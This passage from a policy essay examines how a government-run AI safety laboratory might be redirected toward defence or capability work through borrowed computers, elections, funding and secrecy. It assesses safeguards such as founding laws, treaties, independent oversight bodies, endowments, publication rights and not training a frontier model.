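The laboratory might not own enough chips for its largest training runs. Suppose it has 20,000 and borrows another 80,000 from the Pentagon. A training run that takes three months on all 100,000 would take about fifteen months on the laboratory's own chips, by which time companies would have released better models. The Pentagon official in charge of the borrowed chips could therefore set the laboratory's priorities without any legal authority over it. Even without a threat, a director who wanted the chips next year would hesitate to refuse the official's requests for help. Oak Ridge's reactor-safety researchers were in a similar position when they depended on Milton Shaw for money.

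Borrowed data could also make a laboratory more secretive. Intelligence agencies know a great deal about how foreign hackers work, and a model trained on that knowledge would be better at recognising attacks. But the agencies would probably insist that researchers use the data in secure rooms and keep the results secret. A safety team could end up with a classified project because it accepted a useful dataset, without anyone having planned it.

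The earliest evidence would be in the agreements for sharing computers, especially any clause that gives the owner's jobs priority. If those agreements were secret, researchers might notice that safety experiments were waiting longer for machine time, or that projects with a defence partner never seemed to wait.

### How long might the purpose last?

Even a moderate risk becomes large if politicians get several chances to redirect the laboratory. If each election carries a probability p of redirection, and the elections are independent, the chance that the original purpose survives n elections is (1 − p)^n. With a one-in-three risk at each election, the chance of surviving four elections is about 20%.

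| Risk at each election | Survives one | Survives two | Survives four |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| One in ten | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| One in twenty | 95% | 90% | 81% |

Four presidential elections take up to sixteen years, which isn't long for a national laboratory. To have a 90% chance of keeping its purpose through all four, the laboratory could face only about a 2.6% risk of being redirected at each election.

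These risk figures are invented, and there is too little history to measure the real ones. A one-in-three risk seems plausible for an American laboratory that exists only by a president's order, given what happened to the testing institute when the president changed. Establishing the laboratory by law should lower the risk, but the American and British institutes are too few to show by how much.

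The calculation also leaves out what happens between elections. If clearances, secrecy and borrowed computers add a separate 5% risk of redirection each year, a laboratory that faces a 10% risk at each election has only a 29% chance of keeping its purpose for sixteen years. But a redirection may not be permanent. If politicians redirect the laboratory at one election in three, and restore a redirected laboratory equally often, it has about a 51% chance of pursuing its original purpose after the fourth election, though by then it may have lost the people who knew how to do the work.

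### Why redirection might fail

Many people would resist, starting with the scientists. The Mansfield reviews show that professional judgement can protect research only up to a point. The Navy's scientific officers, who knew the projects best, initially disqualified only 5 of 200 in general physics, but their superiors raised the number to 47. In Air Force astronomy, a review team with no astronomers rejected 88 projects. A senior official reinstated 73 of them because he thought they could help with communications and surveillance, so the astronomers kept their work by accepting the new test of military usefulness.

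Resignations would hurt a frontier laboratory more than most government bodies, because few people know how to train the most advanced models and they can earn more at a company. If twenty of them left in a month, the director might have to delay a training run, and the president would have to explain the delay. Staff have the most influence while they are still threatening to resign, because once the objectors have left, the remaining staff are more likely to accept the change. Secrecy rules may also prevent those who resign from saying why they left, as happened to Rotblat.

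The laboratory's allies in Congress could defend its purpose more easily if it were written into law. McNollgast count the United States among the countries with the most points at which someone can block legislation, so a single friendly committee might stop a change to the law. A British government with a majority can change a law much more easily. Congress can also refuse to pay for a president's plan, as it did with part of the Genesis Mission. But blocking a bill doesn't stop a president from appointing a new director, and Senator Budd's letter in defence of the testing centre did not get its reports published again.

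Public demand for safety is the most promising of these protections and the hardest to predict. A serious accident could make voters want a strong, independent safety laboratory. It could also make them want the government to take control of AI quickly, and a frightened public may not object if the officials who do so come from the security services.

Redirection is less certain than the list of mechanisms suggests, because scientists, legislators and voters can each make it harder. They are much less able to resist gradual changes, such as a new hiring rule or a shared computer, because no single step seems worth resigning over.

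### Would a frontier developer be more vulnerable than a testing institute?

A government can easily damage a small institute by leaving it without a director or stopping it from publishing, and few voters will notice. Officials would find it much harder to close or ignore a laboratory with a budget of $10 billion a year, because its suppliers, its employees and some members of Congress would have a reason to protect it.

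But those supporters would protect the laboratory's budget more than its purpose. A chip supplier or a member of Congress with a data centre in their district could be just as happy if the laboratory worked on weapons. The government would also gain far more by redirecting a frontier developer than a testing institute. Taking over an institute would give officials some skilled testers and perhaps early access to companies' models, while taking over a developer would give them the model itself, the computers and the people who can build the next one.

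The damage would also be harder to undo. A minister who narrows a testing institute's work can widen it again the next year by hiring a few researchers. If a president gives a frontier model to the armed forces, a successor can order them to stop using it, but can't erase what they learned from it or be sure every copy is gone.

For these reasons, a public frontier developer is probably at greater risk of becoming a capability project than a testing institute, even though it is less likely to close through neglect. The risk would be smaller if the laboratory studied other developers' models or trained weaker ones of its own, because a defence ministry would have less to take. But the laboratory would then learn less about the most advanced systems, and studying those was the main reason for building it.

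## What could keep a public laboratory on safety research?

The founders of a public laboratory can't stop a later government from wanting to use it for something else, but they can make redirecting it harder or leave that government with less to gain. Most proposals, such as a founding law or a treaty, are meant to make redirection harder.

### A purpose fixed in law

The commerce secretary could rewrite the American testing centre's mission by announcement because no law set out what the centre was for. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, tried to change that with the AI Security and Innovation Act, which reached the House on 18 June 2026. The science committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to none. If it became law, changing the centre's purpose would require another act of Congress.

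But the bill would mostly protect the purpose that the centre acquired in 2025. The committee's main text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have the centre measure AI risks, including those to national and economic security, help companies and agencies share information about them, and support American leadership in AI. The text does not contain the word "safety". A law preserves whichever purpose has enough support when legislators vote on it, and in 2026 that purpose was security.

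House Science Committee members added some safety research. The committee's *Full Committee Markup* lists amendments on interpretability, standards for AI agents, and tracking autonomous AI research, in which AI systems help build their successors. That last subject is close to what worries Andy Burnham, and Lutnick's 2025 mission statement includes nothing like it.

Other changes gave the security agencies more say. The House Science Committee's 16 June draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would have had the centre and its parent institute define which AI systems the law covered. The later text requires them to coordinate the definition with the director of national intelligence and the head of the cyber-defence agency, among others. It also drops a duty to publish the centre's standards and guidelines.

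The bill would have prevented little of what happened to the centre in 2026. Officials could still have stopped it from publishing evaluations, because both versions let the director decide whether to release them. They could also have dismissed its director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The bill requires the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months but doesn't give the director a fixed term. A confident director could, however, use the seat it offers in White House discussions of AI policy and the right to send advice directly to the National Security Council.

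The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's regular budget, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the sum insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the committee's chairman, said the right figure might be higher still. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the bill under a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. The bill also lets the centre hire no more than 15 experts outside the normal pay rules.

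The law would expire five years after it took effect. If the president signed it in early 2027, it would protect the centre through one presidential election and lapse in early 2032. Opponents could end it without a repeal by declining to renew it.

In December 2026, even that modest protection looked unlikely to become law soon. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in September that no vote on regulating AI was expected soon. AIP's tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), still showed no action after the committee vote in mid-November. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also have a broader draft, which FedScoop reported would authorise $100 million a year for three years, but most Democrats disliked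 its limits on state AI laws.

### A treaty among several states

No single election can change the purpose of a laboratory that several governments founded together. CERN is the usual model. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, which twelve states signed in 1953, the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. An amendment takes effect only if every member state accepts it in writing. A defence minister who wanted a secret programme at CERN would therefore need every other government's consent, and would have to hide the work from physicists of many nationalities who expect to read each other's results.

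The ban has held for more than seventy years, partly because of what CERN studies, and CERN still does not classify its results. Physics Today's *I. I. Rabi and the birth of CERN* points out that in the late 1940s people did not yet see high-energy physics as remote from defence, and that talk of physics brought bombs and state secrets to mind. The founders therefore had to guard against a real temptation to do military work, and they did so largely by choosing what to build. They ruled out a nuclear reactor from the start because of its obvious military uses, and built particle accelerators instead. As particle physics moved further from weapons, governments had less and less reason to break the rule.

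Urenco is a harder test because armies want the enriched uranium it makes. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together for power stations, in a treaty that forbade them to use the joint technology for nuclear weapons. The three governments kept their promise, although Britain already had its own bomb programme and so gave up little. But in the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, stole centrifuge designs and used them to help build Pakistan's bomb. A treaty can bind the states that sign it but won't prevent theft, and a frontier model is much easier to copy than a centrifuge.

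People who want a "CERN for AI" often borrow CERN's name without its ban on military work or its rule that results be published. Bengio's proposed network of laboratories comes closest to the ban, since its members would promise not to seek military dominance, but it would break the publication rule by keeping its defensive methods secret. The Oxford Martin blueprint for a group of middle powers gives national security as one of its reasons, which a ban on military work would contradict. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a more drastic proposal for a multinational consortium that alone would be allowed to build advanced AI, with its members enforcing a ban on everyone else. They did not address how to get governments to agree. Such a consortium would need stricter safeguards than the other proposals, because whoever took it over would have no competitor.

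The voting rules would matter as much as any ban. When governments founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, the United States started with about 61% of the votes. An AI project might have to offer similar terms to the country that supplies most of the chips. If that country changed its mind about focusing on safety research, the other members could do little to block it on ordinary decisions, such as what to train next.

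A treaty also takes a long time to establish. Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from the first proposal for a European laboratory to the ratification of CERN's convention. AI developers release several generations of models in four years. Members can also leave a treaty organization, as Spain did when it withdrew from CERN in 1969. It rejoined in 1983.

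The European Union has a quicker alternative that took far less effort than a treaty. The rules of its current research programme, Horizon Europe, limit funding to work with a civil focus. But the programme ends in 2027, and in July 2025 the European Commission proposed opening its successor to dual-use research, so the restriction may last only seven years.

### Separating the safety judge from the promoter

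A safety team inside an agency that promotes the technology can lose its budget or influence whenever safety conflicts with promotion, as happened at the Atomic Energy Commission before Congress split it in 1974. That year Congress also made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, fully independent of the Department of Transportation, whose aviation agency both regulated and promoted flying. Congress reasoned that nobody can properly criticise an agency from inside it.

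Two recent accidents supported the case for making the National Transportation Safety Board independent. In June 1972, a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and the pilots barely landed the plane. The board recommended changes to the door, but the Federal Aviation Administration accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer instead of ordering them. In March 1974, a door failed on another DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

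Independence alone would not have saved them, because the board could, and still can, only recommend changes. But it publishes its findings, the transportation secretary has to answer its recommendations in writing within 90 days, and it sends its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so officials can't quietly cut the request.

The board has also shown it can criticise the armed forces. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That December the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, publicly criticised a clause in the annual defence bill that she said would weaken safety improvements made since the crash. Congress passed the bill with the clause in it. Officials at a laboratory inside the Pentagon would probably not have objected in public.

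Even this board is open to political pressure. By law, a president may dismiss its members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but in May 2025 Trump removed its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, without publicly giving a reason. American courts have become more likely to side with presidents in such cases. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

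Some members of Congress have considered moving the AI testing centre out of the Commerce Department, according to Transformer, because a department devoted to economic growth may not want to hear that a product is dangerous. They discussed moving it to the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the State Department. The first two have computers and secure facilities, but both would put the testers under officials with their own AI programmes. Obernolte's bill allows a study of a less risky option, which is to make the centre a separate agency within Commerce.

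Independence also makes it harder for a laboratory to get access. A crash investigator can demand the wreckage and the flight recorder, but an AI laboratory with no such powers and no powerful parent body would depend on companies to let it in. In June 2026 the testing centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the company had to switch it off, but Transformer reports that the results appear to have had little influence on what the government did. A fully separate body might have had even less influence.

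### Money that politicians can't withdraw each year

An annual budget gives politicians a chance to add conditions every year. Suppose each budget vote carries a 5% risk that legislators will turn the laboratory toward defence. Over sixteen years of annual votes, the chance that the original purpose survives is 0.95^16, or 44%. Four-year settlements would require only four votes over the same period, raising the chance to 0.95^4, or 81%. The improvement would be smaller if having fewer votes made politicians fight harder over each one.

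Congress can also break a multi-year funding settlement. From the 1970s it approved money for public broadcasting two years ahead, to make it harder for politicians to punish stations for their programmes. In July 2025 it took back $1.1 billion it had already approved. The corporation that distributed the money began closing down the following month.

An endowment is harder to take back, since the laboratory owns the money and funds its work from the returns. If it can safely spend 4% of the endowment a year, the endowment must be 25 times its annual budget. An institute with a budget of $80 million a year, roughly what Britain spends on its own institute, would need $2 billion, which a government or a few very rich donors could provide. A frontier laboratory with a budget of $10 billion a year would need $250 billion, more than four times Harvard's endowment. An endowment is therefore practical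 for a small institute but almost impossible for a frontier developer, which needs the safeguard more.

A fee on frontier AI companies could pay for safety research, and because the law would fix the amount, the companies could not threaten to stop giving. In 2010 Congress created a similar charge on health insurance plans to help pay for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, an independent American body that compares medical treatments. In 2019 Congress extended the arrangement for ten years, so it does not vote on the money annually. But legislators put conditions on the institute from the beginning. It may not judge treatments against a fixed price for each extra year of healthy life, a subject many politicians wanted to avoid. A fee for safety research would likewise protect the purpose legislators agreed to, including any gaps they left in it.

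Mixed funding prevents any single funder from closing a laboratory, but it can still leave one funder with a lot of influence. The Smithsonian Institution, which runs America's national museums, gets about three-fifths of its money from the federal government and the rest from sources such as gifts and its endowment. In May 2025 President Trump announced that he had dismissed the director of its National Portrait Gallery. The Smithsonian insisted that staffing was its own decision, but she resigned two weeks later.

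The richest private donors to AI safety research are often the companies whose models the researchers would test. Anthropic and Amazon already help fund Britain's Alignment Project. Their funding may be harmless in a grant programme for mathematicians, but it would be a problem in an institute that has to judge whether Anthropic's next model is safe. Foundations without shares in AI companies would be better partners, though some have strong views about which risks deserve attention.

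### A protected right to publish

Secrecy makes the other kinds of redirection hard to notice, so a right to publish would help expose them even where it could not stop them. The right needs an exception for findings that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a complete account of how testers got a model to design a pathogen, but it would be difficult to keep that exception narrow.

The United States has long had a rule of this kind for universities. In 1985 President Reagan directed that the results of federally funded basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that officials should classify the work where national security required control. They could not informally pressure scientists to withhold unclassified results. The rule requires officials to make a formal, recorded decision, but it does little to limit which results they may classify, and a government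 laboratory would probably need a stronger version.

Biologists have tried withholding only the dangerous details. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to remove key methods from two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials then struggled to find a way to share those methods with the scientists who needed them for vaccines and surveillance. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both journals published the papers in full. A laboratory that expects to withhold methods should decide in advance who may read them, because it won't have time to set up a system once a dispute has begun.

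When publication depends on permission, officials can decide case by case what the public sees, as they could at the American testing centre after the halt of June 2026. The halt was less complete than ABC News suggested in November, when it carried the report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST lists an item on a second Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and a joint evaluation with the British institute. It also lists practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI, and a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, open for comment until February 2027. The claim that the centre published nothing after July is therefore wrong.

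A better rule would make publication the default. The rule could require the laboratory to release its overall findings within, say, 90 days, but let a panel that included outside scientists withhold particular methods. The panel would publish a notice for each withheld item with the date, general subject and review date. Outsiders would then know if the share of secret work had grown, for example from 5% to 50%, without reading any of it.

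An important provision of Obernolte's bill would instead bar the centre from making public any information a company had shared with it unless the company agreed, and would exempt that information from the Freedom of Information Act. Companies might refuse to cooperate without this protection, since testers see their trade secrets. But a company could use it to keep an embarrassing fact out of an otherwise public report.

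Open publication also has a drawback in a race, because a rival can read everything, including safety methods that happen to improve capability. Armstrong's model suggests that sharing pure safety methods can help both sides, but it is a poor argument for publishing a technique that makes a model better at hacking.

### Doing without a frontier model

The laboratory could also study other developers' models or train only small ones, so that it would have no frontier model for a president to give to the armed forces.

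A good deal of safety research is already done without building a frontier model. Britain's institute tested companies' models before release and found that frontier systems were becoming harder to monitor. IARPA's teams searched for backdoors only in fairly small models. Researchers can also download open-weight models that are closer to the frontier, such as GLM-5.2.

The laboratory would still find it hard to learn when a model starts to deceive its trainers. Researchers may want to stop a training run at many points, change the data and run it again, and companies rarely let outsiders do that with their best models. Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, as IARPA's teams found with one of their methods. A laboratory that relies on companies for access to their models can also lose that access. The voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States give testers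 no right to it, though Parliament or Congress could require companies to provide it.

A laboratory without a frontier model may still own many chips, which a government could take. Spreading the computers across institutions would reduce that danger. The science committee backed a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent on the same day it approved the testing centre's bill. The programme has been a pilot since 2024 and gives academics access to computing power and data. Roll Call quotes Obernolte's fear that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". A network of university teams would be slower than one big laboratory at work that needed a hundred thousand chips at once, but a president could not redirect it by replacing one director.

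### What each safeguard blocks, and what an emergency would undo

| Safeguard | Mission rewritten by new leaders | Conditions on money | Secrecy and clearances | Model handed to the military | Dependence on borrowed computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose in law | Yes, until repeal or expiry | No | No | Only if the law forbids it | No |
| Treaty | Yes, for any one state | Partly | Yes, if it requires publication | Partly, but not theft | No |
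| Separate safety body | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Long-term money | No | Partly | No | No | Partly, if it buys chips |
| Right to publish | No, but exposes it | No, but exposes it | Partly | No | No |
| No frontier model | No | No | Partly, with fewer secrets to guard | Yes | Partly, with less need for chips |

The first four safeguards depend on officials obeying rules that an emergency may let them suspend. If a president declared an emergency after a large AI-enabled attack, officials could classify the laboratory's results and give the Pentagon priority on its computers within a week. Private owners can go to court, as steel companies did in 1952 when Truman seized their mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. A government laboratory has no owner who could sue, and its director works for the president.

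A treaty would offer a little more protection, because the other members would object if one country tried to redirect the laboratory. But the country hosting the computers could take control of the building before the members' council met. The members could store parts of a model in different countries so that no country could run it alone, but this would make everyday research slower and more awkward.

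Founders could put a time limit on emergency control, for example by ending it after 60 days unless legislators voted to continue it. American experience with such limits is discouraging. Congress passed a law in 1976 to limit open-ended emergencies, but presidents have renewed the emergency Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since.

Officials can't recall published papers or requisition a model that the laboratory never trained. They could still order its staff to start building one, but a laboratory with small models and a modest number of chips would need months and a great deal of new equipment to do it. That delay would give legislators and the staff some time to object.
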